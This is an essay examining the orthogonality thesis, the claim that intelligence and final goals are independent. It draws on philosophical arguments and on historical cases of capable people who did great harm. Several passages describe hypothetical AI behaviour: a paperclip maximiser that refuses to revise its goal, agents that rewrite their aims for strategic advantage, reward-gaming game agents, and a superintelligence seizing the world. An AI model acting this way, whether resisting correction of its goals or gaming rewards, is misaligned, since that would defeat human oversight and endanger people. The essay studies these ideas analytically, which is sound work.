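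An internalist might answer that the professor lacks some knowledge that a mind superior to hers in every way would have. But we would then need a reason to think that intelligence would provide it. She already knows the arguments and could produce new ones. On the internalist's own account, she lacks a judgement that motivates her, and writing another ten papers might not give her one. The argument therefore uses "knowing what one ought to do" in two senses. The second premise is plausible if the phrase means being able to work out the right answers, but the third is guaranteed only if it means having a judgement that motivates.

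The best hope for the argument is that the two senses coincide. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp how bad agony is without being repelled by it, in which case the professor has missed something real about the drowning child. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Bostrom would reply that an agent might be unable to fully grasp such truths and still be an outstanding planner.

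A mind that saw and followed the moral truth could still be bad for us. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence that obeyed it would convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so it would replace us. He recalls that Bostrom suggested a compromise in *Superintelligence* of keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and using the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

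### Getting morality from reason alone

Followers of Kant have another reason to expect a smarter mind to want what is good. They think that reason itself, and not just a belief about moral facts, tells an agent what to aim at. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks that if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational the machine was, the better its values would be.

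Alan Gewirth made one of the most detailed attempts to show how this could work, in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Armstrong mentions that at least one writer on machine ethics, A. Kornai, has taken it as a starting point. In outline, it asks any agent to reason as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I can't pursue any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as goods that I need.
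3. I must therefore claim a right that others not take them from me.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Others are agents with purposes too, so consistency requires me to grant them the same right.

Even a paperclip maker has a purpose, so the first step of the argument applies to it. If every later step is sound, a smarter agent should be quicker to notice that it contradicts itself by harming people.

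The third step is weak because an agent can need its freedom and guard it fiercely without claiming that anybody owes it anything. A chess player needs her queen and tries hard to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent would violate her rights by capturing it. If the agent doesn't claim a right for itself, the argument can't extend that right to others.

An agent might not care that it contradicts itself. Bostrom discusses a similar case in the theory of probability. If someone's degrees of belief are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that each look favourable to her but together guarantee a loss. She has reason to correct her beliefs if she expects to meet such a bookmaker, but otherwise the correction may not be worth the effort. An agent that treats its own freedom as sacred and other people's as worthless may be inconsistent in Gewirth's sense, but the inconsistency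 need not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

### Reflecting on one's own aims

Müller and Cannon criticise how the orthogonality thesis is used in the usual argument that AI endangers humanity's survival. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and its second is the thesis itself. They say the first premise is about general intelligence, which includes reflecting on goals, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

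Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. Taking control of the world would require planning, science, persuasion and a good understanding of people, all of which are useful as means to an end. This seems right, since a successful con artist has to understand guilt, loyalty and gratitude but doesn't need to feel any of them towards his victims.

Müller and Cannon would still ask why a machine with such a mind wouldn't use it to examine its own goal. They list four answers a defender of the orthogonality thesis might give: the machine can't reflect on its goals, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first answer because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can, and the last because a machine's goals are what it acts to achieve. He doesn't know how often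 a machine would reflect on its final goals. People do so more than other animals, but he admits that extending this trend to superintelligence would be a wild extrapolation.

He bases his case on the remaining answer, that an agent which reflects on its final goal will hardly ever revise it. Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two options by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Dung gives a human example. If I want my football team to win, I have a reason not to change my loyalties, because I might end up playing for the other side.

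The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond its narrow standard and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips were never its final goal. Its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible. Someone who thinks that every clever mind would come to follow moral truth rejects that assumption. The reply also makes the theory hard to test, because whenever an agent changed its aim after reflection, we could say that it had a different aim all along.

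Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that a machine built to win at Go should think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but never realise that some things matter more than winning. According to Häggström, the machine can think of any moral claim that we can, but it may not accept it. Intelligence helps a mind discover truths and reject falsehoods, so a smarter mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "killing everyone is bad" is true independently of anyone's goals, a smart machine should come to believe it. If the claim is not true in that way, failing to believe it is no sign of stupidity. The dispute over two senses of intelligence therefore depends on whether moral realism is true.

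People do seem to change their final goals. They adopt religions and lose their faith. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests she may already want to become a person who cares in that way, so the change may serve a goal she has now. Häggström suspects human flexibility comes from confusion, since most of us don't know what our final goals are or whether we have any. Dung says we might count only basic drives as final goals, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning.

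All three can explain the human cases without giving up the theory, but none has shown that the explanations are correct. Humans are our only example of minds with general intelligence, and their aims appear to drift, which is some evidence against the claim that every intelligent mind protects its aims. But people also talk themselves into fanaticism, so this isn't evidence that aims drift towards the good.

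### When an agent would change its aims

An agent that protects its aims does so because this usually serves them, but Bostrom lists four situations in which it doesn't. An agent might change its aims to impress others, or because others want it to have different ones. It might have an aim about its own aims, such as a wish to be compassionate. Or it might drop a part of its aims that takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to matter.

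*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the fullest treatment of the social cases. An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, and its utility function scores outcomes by how much it wants them. In one example, an AGI that wants paperclips promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Alice can see that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly, and both end up worse off. If the AGI could visibly rewrite its aims so that it hated breaking promises, Alice would trust it and it would end up with more paperclips.

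Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that would account for most such changes to an agent's aims. The agent must expect the change to turn out better by its old aims, it must care how others will treat it, and the others must be able to see its aims, at least in part. An agent far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't care how others treat it, so it would keep its aims.

They therefore split the orthogonality thesis into two versions. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any aim in any environment. In the weak version, each such combination need only be possible in some environment. The intelligence of an agent among rivals would influence which aims it ended up with, so their examples count against the strong version but not the weak one.

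Some of these changes would make an agent nicer to deal with, but others would make it worse. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but if both agents have done this, neither gets anything. An agent might also try to deter attacks by making itself want revenge even when taking revenge would harm it.

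A series of sensible changes can even turn an aim into its opposite. A paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each rewrites its aims to care equally about both products. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its aims. Because they now value both products equally, they consider an enormous number of thumbtacks worth giving up all paperclips for, and they agree. The original paperclip maker now hates paperclips, although it approved of every step. Miller and colleagues think a careful agent would guard against this by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad by its original aims.

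In the harshest environment they consider, many equally advanced agents compete for barely enough resources, and any agent that falls slightly behind dies. Suppose each agent devotes a share *p* of its concern to being an attractive ally or a frightening enemy, and the rest to its original aim. If a higher *p* brings in more resources, the survivors are those that keep raising it, and *p* approaches 1, leaving almost nothing of their original aims. The agents could prevent this by agreeing to limit *p*, but each would be tempted to cheat. All of this is game theory with invented agents, so it shows what could happen, not how often it would. No agent in these cases changes its aims because it has discovered that they were wrong.

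### Learning about people and caring about them

Good aims may come from the way a mind learns rather than from arguments it hears later. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of the world and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. A child who learns what frightens her brother, what he remembers and when he is pretending also learns what hurts him. Railton points to evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a machine with high general intelligence might have a sensitivity to ethical considerations that nobody could easily remove without damaging its other abilities.

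If he is right, becoming very intelligent might normally lead to decent aims, though he doesn't claim that it must. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which would be consistent with this.

Dung replies that the thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of *moral reasoning*. A paperclip maker may be better than anyone at telling right from wrong and still want only paperclips. This is a good answer if Railton means that intelligent minds will understand ethics. It is a weaker one if he means that they will come to care about it, because then his claim is about where final goals come from. When the child sees her brother cry, she may learn what hurts him and, in the same moment, come to want to stop. Whether this would happen in a mind without a human upbringing or brain is an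 empirical question, and research on psychopaths can't settle it.

Trained machines give some evidence that intelligence and aims are independent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and adjusts itself to collect more reward, and its designers decide what earns the reward. Dung points out that a program can become excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose, as long as it isn't too rare for the program to learn from. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles with great skill because this scores more than playing as the designers intended. Dung admits that it is an open question whether a program could learn to handle a wide range of real-world problems from just any reward. He thinks critics of the thesis should try to show that some abilities can be learned only by minds with particular aims.

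Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, comes close to attempting this. He argues that a mind with one fixed goal and no other values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts matter to a decision. To eliminate everything that might get in its way, the paperclip maker would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and so on without end. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop the termites makes rust more likely. Even a computer made of every particle in the universe couldn't check all the combinations.

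Living things avoid the problem because evolution has given them a great many built-in preferences that rule out most options immediately. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating its chance of being poisoned. Heylighen thinks that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pick up similar preferences from the human writing they are trained on. If someone asks one to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest using human flesh as raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step. So he concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these programs.

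He is right that no mind can consider everything and that any capable mind needs shortcuts, but those shortcuts don't have to be moral. A burglar planning a break-in ignores hurricanes and nesting birds, and he doesn't need to be moral to see that they are irrelevant. The paperclip maker doesn't need to eliminate every possible obstacle, just as a chess player doesn't need to examine every possible game to win. And if a language model gets its values from what people wrote, then its decency comes from the writers, and different texts might have given it different values. Dung adds that commercial language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned from text, so the text isn't the only influence on them.

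### What competition would favour

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that we can't expect intelligence to lead to human morality, that very strange minds are possible, and that a machine can understand our values perfectly without adopting them. It rejects only the idea that a mind that keeps reflecting on and improving itself would stay devoted to something as trivial as paperclips.

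The argument, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, is that a fixed goal such as making paperclips puts a mind at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a category that suits everyday human purposes, so a mind whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep working out what counts as one. It would also have to resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that value intelligence for its own sake and don't have this burden. Over time, according to the essay, the rivals win. Human desires are supposed to show the same tendency on a small scale, since an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

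But a paperclip maker has every reason to pursue intelligence as a means of making paperclips. It could behave just like its rivals until they were no longer dangerous, then make its paperclips. According to the essay, having that aim would still be a disadvantage, and in a close race small disadvantages decide the winner. Nobody has measured this disadvantage, and it might be tiny. One reader also objected that ants aren't clever at all, yet have done extremely well by being numerous and well suited to their surroundings.

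The essay concedes that a mind with a foolish aim might get far enough ahead to eliminate all its competitors, leaving no rivals for selection to act on, and it treats this possibility as the crux. It replies that staying in control would be an enormous intellectual task, so the winner would have to keep getting smarter. But the winner might well do so in order to make more paperclips, without changing its aim.

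According to the essay, its view would lose support if, for example, increasingly capable machines kept exactly the aims they were trained to have while their understanding of the world changed radically, or if machines that could modify themselves protected the aims they had inherited. If its prediction is right, the most successful minds will want more intelligence above all else, and they may not care at all whether we survive.

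## Capable people who did great harm

Historians, courts and a prison psychologist have left detailed records of some clever people who did great harm, whereas the paperclip maker is imaginary and people can argue indefinitely about what it would do. Any one of these cases refutes the claim that a clever person always behaves well. It is harder to find out what the person's ability contributed to the harm, and this varied a good deal from case to case.

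### Murder as administration

On 20 January 1942, fifteen German officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Reinhard Heydrich, head of the SS's security office, chaired the meeting. Hitler had already authorised the killing, and it was well under way in the east. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the men did not debate whether to go ahead. The House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial now in the villa, says their only question was how to organise the murders.

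Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, count ten university-educated men among the fifteen at the Wannsee Conference. Eight had studied law, and eight had doctorates, though a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now. Their training helped them run the genocide like any other administrative procedure, with several ministries cooperating, and try to give it a legal framework. Follow-up meetings in 1942 dealt with people of partly Jewish descent, forced sterilisation and the compulsory divorce of mixed couples. The Propaganda Ministry had reservations about the divorces because it could predict how the Vatican would respond. The division of labour also let each official think of himself as one link in a chain and therefore not responsible.

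However, some of the most important men in that room had no degree. Heinrich Müller, who ran the Gestapo, had not finished secondary school. Neither Heydrich, a former naval officer, nor Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, had been to university.

The historian Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of Heydrich's office for *An Uncompromising Generation* and found that about two-thirds had been to university and about a third had doctorates. Christian Ingrao, who studied about eighty SS intellectuals in *Believe and Destroy*, argues that most sincerely believed in Nazism and used their academic training to develop its ideas. Otto Ohlendorf, for instance, studied law and economics, ran the security service's domestic intelligence, and then commanded a killing unit in the Soviet Union. He later told a court at Nuremberg that the unit had murdered about 90,000 people in the year he led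 it.

Less intelligent men would probably have done less harm. A writer in The New York Review of Books finds it hard to believe that Hitler's regime would have lasted even twelve years if he had had only "jailbirds and lunatics" around him. Shooting people at the edge of a ditch doesn't take much intelligence, but it takes a good deal more to find them all over a continent, get hold of the trains, and keep half a dozen ministries from obstructing one another.

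It is harder to say whether cleverer men would have seen that they were wrong. The Nazi case for murder included false factual claims, such as the claim that the Jews had started the war, which Joseph Goebbels repeated in a leading article two months before the conference. A sharper or more independent thinker might have noticed that these claims were false. But Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe five of the participants as opportunists who joined the Nazi Party only once it was securely in power. A man who helps organise a massacre to advance his career doesn't need to believe the propaganda, so correcting his beliefs may not stop him.

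### The Nuremberg intelligence tests

Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist on the prison staff at Nuremberg, gave an intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis on trial there after the war. In an interview in Cabinet's *Bats and Dancing Bears*, the psychologist Eric Zillmer puts their average at 128, compared with 100 for the general population. The Vintage News (2016) gives the highest score as 143, for Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, followed by 141 for Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands. History Room (2021) lists the lowest as 106, for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper. Hermann Göring was delighted with his score of 138, but called the test unreliable after learning that two other defendants had scored higher.

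He had a point, though a self-serving one. Gilbert gave the test in a German adaptation of the English original, so any comparison with an American average is rough. He was a social psychologist with little experience of diagnostic testing, according to The Paris Review, and apart from the chaplains he was the only American officer on the prison staff who spoke German. Zillmer adds that the defendants asked for another try when they got something wrong. If Gilbert allowed this, the scores are too high.

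A bigger problem is that the defendants were not typical Nazis. They had run ministries, armies and a central bank, and people who rise to such posts tend to score well whatever their politics. The British cabinet never took the same test, so we can't compare the two groups. The scores don't show that Nazis were cleverer than other people, or that clever people were more likely to become Nazis. They don't track guilt within the group either, since the tribunal acquitted Schacht but sentenced both Seyss-Inquart and Streicher to death. But even if every score were fifteen points too high, most of these men would still be above average, which is enough to show that such crimes don't require stupidity.

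The defendants' American examiners disagreed about whether they were mentally ill. In *The Real Psychiatrist Who Inspired the Nuremberg Movie*, Waxman (2025) reports that the army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley considered them intelligent opportunists with no mental disorder, while Gilbert took a different view. The disagreement matters to internalists who think that moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal. They can treat the defendants as exceptions if Gilbert was right, but if Kelley was right, they have to say that these men never really judged their crimes to be wrong, or that ambition outweighed the judgement.

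### Greed with a good grasp of accounting

People can also do great harm without wanting anything unusual. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of the American energy company Enron, wanted to be rich and successful. He was so good at his job that *CFO* magazine gave him an award in 1999.

That same year, Enron owned shares in an internet company that it had bought for $10 million. They were now worth about $300 million, but Enron wasn't yet free to sell them. Fastow set up a partnership that promised to compensate Enron if the price fell. The partnership mostly owned Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the partnership would be unable to pay if both share prices fell together. Fastow also ran the partnership, so he stood to gain from a deal with the company whose finances he was supposed to protect.

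Fastow repeated the idea on a larger scale, using partnerships that helped Enron hide losses until it collapsed in 2001. Thousands of employees lost their jobs, and many also lost their retirement savings. A committee of Enron's directors later reported that Fastow had made more than $30 million from the partnerships. In 2004 he pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy.

Fastow's ability let him steal large sums at Enron in ways that auditors, bankers and shareholders found hard to follow. A less capable thief might have taken little and been caught within days. Nothing suggests that Fastow wanted to ruin anybody. As with Kant's scoundrel, qualities that would have made him valuable in an honest job made him more dangerous.

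### McNamara and the body count

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted to keep South Vietnam from falling to the communists, an aim many decent people shared. He was also famously clever. He had taught at Harvard Business School, applied statistics to the air war against Germany and Japan, and become president of the Ford Motor Company.

The Vietnam War had no stable front line, so nobody could measure progress by ground gained. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, planned to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. McNamara's department counted enemy dead because, under that plan, the number seemed a sensible measure of progress.

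The body count was unreliable because officers' careers depended on it. Some units inflated their figures, and a report could easily list a dead farmer as a guerrilla. Even an accurate count would have been a bad guide to progress, because the enemy could recruit more men and was willing to lose them. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam. Only about 2% thought the body count was a valid way to measure progress.

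It isn't clear that a less intelligent man would have done less harm than McNamara. He might have relied more on the generals' impressions and less on their figures, but Westmoreland would still have wanted to fight a war of attrition, and people who are bad at statistics have also kept hopeless wars going. McNamara's talent probably did the most damage by making the policy look scientific.

A cleverer man might have seen the error sooner, though seeing it didn't take exceptional intelligence, since many of the generals apparently did. McNamara eventually saw it too. On 1 November 1967 he sent President Johnson a memorandum recommending that the United States stop bombing North Vietnam and send no more troops. Johnson rejected the advice, and McNamara left office a few months later without making his doubts public. He understood by then what was wrong, but lacked either the power or the courage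 to stop it. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war, and well over half of the American deaths came after the memorandum. In his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), McNamara admitted that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong".

### Skills for other people's aims

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of a European company that enriched uranium. He took the company's designs home and became a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme. Many Pakistanis consider him a hero because they think the bomb protects them from India. It is harder to defend his network's sales of nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which gave those governments a faster way to pursue aims they already had. He confessed to the sales on Pakistani television in 2004 but later retracted the confession.

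Shoko Asahara, the founder of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, had practised acupuncture and sold herbal remedies, and could not have made a chemical weapon himself. He recruited science graduates who could, including Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry. On 20 March 1995, members of the group released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

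Asahara provided Aum's aim and his followers provided the ability to pursue it, and neither would have been nearly as dangerous alone. Armstrong's oracle argument has the same structure, with an agent of ordinary intelligence consulting a brilliant adviser. Aum's chemists also show that someone with excellent judgement about molecules can still be terrible at judging whom to follow. A cleverer chemist with the same devotion to Asahara would presumably have killed more people.

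### King on reason without morals

Martin Luther King wrote *The Purpose of Education* for the student newspaper while he was an undergraduate at Morehouse College in Atlanta. King (1947) argues that education should make people more efficient and teach them to think, but that an education which stops there may be a menace to society. He suggests that the most dangerous criminal may be a man "gifted with reason, but with no morals."

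King was thinking of Eugene Talmadge, a former governor of Georgia and a white supremacist, who had died a few weeks earlier. King considered him one of the better minds in America and noted that he wore the key of Phi Beta Kappa, an honour society for outstanding students. Yet Talmadge maintained that King was an inferior being. King's father later recalled him asking what Talmadge had used all that precious knowledge for.

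King answers that intelligence needs character, and that a complete education gives people both the power to concentrate and something worthwhile to concentrate on. Aristotle similarly held that virtue sets the goal and cleverness finds the means to reach it.

King's essay says that by every standard Talmadge could think critically, but it also says that critical thinking saves people from prejudice and propaganda. These claims are in tension, because if both are true, Talmadge's critical thinking should have saved him from his views on race. He may have reasoned well about most things and stopped when he got to race, in which case his failure was partly intellectual and more thinking could have helped. Or he may have known better and found racism useful for winning elections, which would make him more like the opportunists at Wannsee. King doesn't choose between these explanations, and Talmadge's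 Phi Beta Kappa key is consistent with both.

### Aaronson's "pretty large angle"

Aaronson defends intelligence against these examples in a 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He accepts that a superintelligent mind could care only about paperclips, just as some people with very high IQs have mastered philosophy, literature and science but now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks such cases are unusual, and that when a mind's goals are so poorly matched to its intelligence, something has normally caused the mismatch.

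Aaronson's main argument is that if intelligence and knowledge had no tendency to improve people's aims, we should want education only for people whose values we already share and ignorance for everyone else, which he can't accept. He grants that the world would be better if Khan had never learned how to build nuclear weapons, but he thinks that, on the whole, education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. It widened their sympathies and helped to bring about the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights.

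He calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis on the scale of a civilisation. He says the Nazi professors were mostly second-raters who resented their betters, while first-rate scientists such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert despised Hitler's ideology. Among the few exceptions he names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He thinks the Allies won partly because being the more moral side helped them attract their many brilliant scientists.

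"Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Aaronson says that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The joke has an exact meaning in statistics, where the correlation between two traits equals the cosine of an angle. At 90 degrees the correlation is 0, and ability tells us nothing about aims. At 80 degrees it is about 0.17, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5. Suppose that we could score everybody's aims from worst to best, and that the two scores followed the usual bell-shaped pattern together. The probability that a person of above-average ability also has better-than-average aims would then be

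$$P = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle. This gives 50% for a right angle, 56% for 80 degrees and 67% for 60 degrees. Aaronson doesn't estimate the angle, and nobody has a good scale for aims. But the formula shows how he could be right while a great many clever people had bad aims. Bostrom could also accept any of these angles, since even a correlation of 0.5 leaves plenty of brilliant villains.

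When readers objected, Aaronson clarified that, in his experience, kindliness doesn't correlate with intelligence or education. He thinks the ability to make justified moral decisions in unfamiliar situations does correlate with them, although neither is necessary or sufficient for it. This is more plausible than saying that clever people are nicer. It also allows for people like McNamara, who can work out the right decision after years of making the wrong one.

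Yudkowsky objected that all this evidence comes from humans, who share many emotions and, in recent times, much of their culture. Learning may improve human motives because of what was already in them. A very different mind could reflect just as hard and end up with different motives. Another reader made a similar objection to the argument about education. He said we can value education as a way of improving people if human brains happen to respond well to it, but we can't infer anything about minds in general from this. Aaronson replied to Yudkowsky that he accepts paperclip-loving minds are possible, but is talking only about the minds people are likely to build. He also says in the post that his answer is partly emotional.

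### Who was free to become a Nazi?

A more basic problem with Aaronson's argument from the war is that some accomplished scientists supported Hitler. Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905, and Johannes Stark in 1919. In 1924, when Hitler was in prison and supporting him helped nobody's career, they jointly published an article praising him. They later campaigned for a "German physics" purged of what they called Jewish influence, above all Einstein's theory of relativity. Both men were full of resentment, as Aaronson's description would lead us to expect, but they were not second-rate physicists.

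Two laureates don't refute a tendency, but it matters how many leading scientists could have supported the Nazis in the first place. In April 1933, the new government passed a law that removed most Jewish professors from the universities and drove out many of the best physicists in the world. Dung restates Aaronson's point as the claim that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler. Many of them left because they had lost their posts. Leo Szilard, John von Neumann and Lise Meitner, all on Aaronson's list, came from Jewish families. Their opposition to Nazism is no evidence that intelligence improves people's aims, since Jews of any intelligence had reason to oppose a party that wanted to get rid of them.

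The chemist Fritz Haber shows how much the expulsions can distort the comparison. He was an ardent German nationalist of Jewish origin who organised the first large chlorine gas attack of the First World War, in 1915, and won a Nobel Prize for his work on making ammonia. In 1933 he resigned as head of his institute instead of dismissing its Jewish staff, and went abroad. A simple count of scientists who left would credit him for leaving. He may deserve that credit for resigning, but we can infer little from his departure about how he would have treated a nationalist dictatorship that had wanted him.

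A fairer test would look only at scientists who were free to choose whether to support the Nazis. Six physicists whom the regime did not class as Jewish were living in Germany at the start of 1933 and had won a Nobel Prize by the end of that year: Planck, Lenard, Stark, Heisenberg, Max von Laue and Erwin Schrödinger. Lenard and Stark were enthusiastic Nazis. Von Laue opposed them openly, and Schrödinger left the country. Planck disliked the regime but stayed at the head of Germany's main scientific society until 1937. Heisenberg never joined the party, but he stayed and did nuclear research during the war. Two of the six, or 33%, actively supported Hitler, while 44% of German voters chose his party in March 1933. Six people are too few to show whether that difference means anything, and voting for a party takes less commitment than campaigning for it. Still, the six did not reject Hitler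 nearly unanimously, as Aaronson describes scientists doing.

The outcome of the war is even weaker evidence. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany, on behalf of a dictator who had purged his own intellectuals. Another said Germany and its allies lost because they had attacked powers with much larger resources. The refugees did help the Allies a great deal, particularly with the atomic bomb, which shows that a country is unwise to expel its best physicists. But the Allies would have gained just as much from scientists motivated only by fear for their families.

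### What education teaches

Aaronson's argument about education survives these objections better, because it covers a much longer period and many more people. But education and intelligence aren't the same thing. Opposition to slavery spread far too quickly for a rise in inborn intelligence to explain it. People read new books and heard new arguments, and enslaved people rebelled and published accounts of their lives. If people's aims improved because of what they learned, what they learned matters as much as how quickly they learned it.

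German education in the same period as Aaronson's war shows the difference. By 1931 the Nazis controlled the national student union, two years before they controlled the country. Jasch and Kreutzmüller call the University of Jena in the 1920s a breeding ground for nationalist thinking. Three of the men at the Wannsee Conference had studied there, and it later became a model Nazi university with a race researcher as its rector. On the day of the conference, a Berlin newspaper advertised a journal whose latest issue favorably reviewed a guide to teaching the "Jewish Question" in schools, though the reviewer wanted a longer section on method.

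A bright pupil would have learned that material faster than a dull one. He might also have been quicker to notice that it was nonsense, especially if he had other books and was not afraid to say what he thought. Which happens more often probably depends on the school and the country. So education can improve people's aims, as Aaronson says, but the evidence for this is mostly about good education.

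### What a single case can prove

Ohlendorf's case alone shows that a highly educated and able man can lack decent aims. Fastow's case shows that extra skill can make ordinary greed more destructive.

Someone could still defend a necessary link between intelligence and goodness by saying that these men weren't intelligent *enough*. Perhaps moral understanding arises only at a level no human has reached. No historical case can refute that, since every historical case is human. But the claim is much less useful, because it allows that people may become more intelligent throughout the whole human range and remain just as wicked. We would have to take it on trust that this changes at some level beyond that range.

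Cases like these also can't show how common such people are. We know about the fifteen men at Wannsee because of what they did there, but historians have little reason to write about German lawyers of the same age and ability who spent 1942 on routine property disputes. Clever people who prevent harm are hard to notice too, because a famine that an agronomist averted leaves no deaths to count. More examples of either kind would not solve this problem. Researchers would have to choose a large group of people without knowing how they behaved, measure their ability, and then find out what they did.

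## Do intelligence and good conduct go together?

Countries with compulsory military service already collect most of the data needed to study whether intelligence and crime are related. Their armies give intelligence tests to most young men, and their courts record the crimes those men commit, so researchers only have to match the two sets of records.

### Test scores and criminal records

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared intelligence and offending among Finnish men born in 1987. The army had tested 21,513 of them in verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning and graded them from 1 to 9. The main result, quoted in *Dull minds and criminal acts* (Thompson, 2015), is that by the age of 21, men in the three lowest grades were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the three highest. The gap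 was similar for the study's other measures of offending and for each kind of reasoning.

Crime generally fell a little with each step up in grade, except at the two ends of the scale. The men with the very lowest scores offended slightly less than those just above them, which Thompson suggests may be because some of them have carers who supervise them. At the top, the decline levelled off or even reversed slightly, as Stewart-Williams notes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*.

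One of Thompson's readers points out that the army tests men who have already started their service, so the sample leaves out those who chose civilian service, had an exemption or dropped out in the first two weeks. Some of the missing men probably had very low scores, and some may have had long criminal records, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 3.6.

### Comparing brothers

Even a large gap doesn't show that low intelligence causes crime. Poverty or neglect could hold back a boy's reasoning and also push him towards crime. Brothers usually share parents, a home and a family income, so one check is whether the higher-scoring brother is less likely to have a conviction.

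In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared intelligence test scores with court records of violent crime up to 2009 for 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Among the full brothers in the data, 6.6% had at least one conviction for a violent crime. These men averaged 3.9 on a nine-point intelligence scale and the rest averaged 5.2, a difference of roughly ten IQ points. The two groups still overlapped a great deal, and a randomly chosen man with a conviction would have a higher score than a randomly chosen man without one about 30% of the time.

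Frisell and colleagues used a probit model, which treats each man as having an underlying tendency towards violent crime and estimates how far it falls for each extra point on the test. Among unrelated men it fell by 0.19 standard deviations per point. Allowing for family income, single mothers and the size of the town barely changed this figure. Comparing brothers reduced it much more, to 0.16 for half-brothers who grew up apart, 0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together, and 0.10 for full brothers.

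If one man's risk of a violent conviction is 6%, a man with 15 more IQ points would have a risk of about 2.7% based on the figure of 0.19, or about 4% based on the comparison of full brothers.

Some of the drop comes from errors in the test. Full brothers tend to have similar scores, so a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep makes up more of the difference between them than of the difference between strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that errors of a realistic size would reduce 0.19 only to between 0.14 and 0.17. The rest of the drop must come from something that brothers share. The link that remains among brothers isn't necessarily an effect of intelligence either, because brothers also differ in their friends, their temperaments and many of their genes.

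### Crimes that nobody recorded

Both studies count convictions, so they miss offenders who are never caught. A clever burglar might wear gloves, choose a house with no camera, and have a better story ready for the police. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) looked for this pattern in a long-running American survey that follows people from adolescence into adulthood. Offenders with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest.

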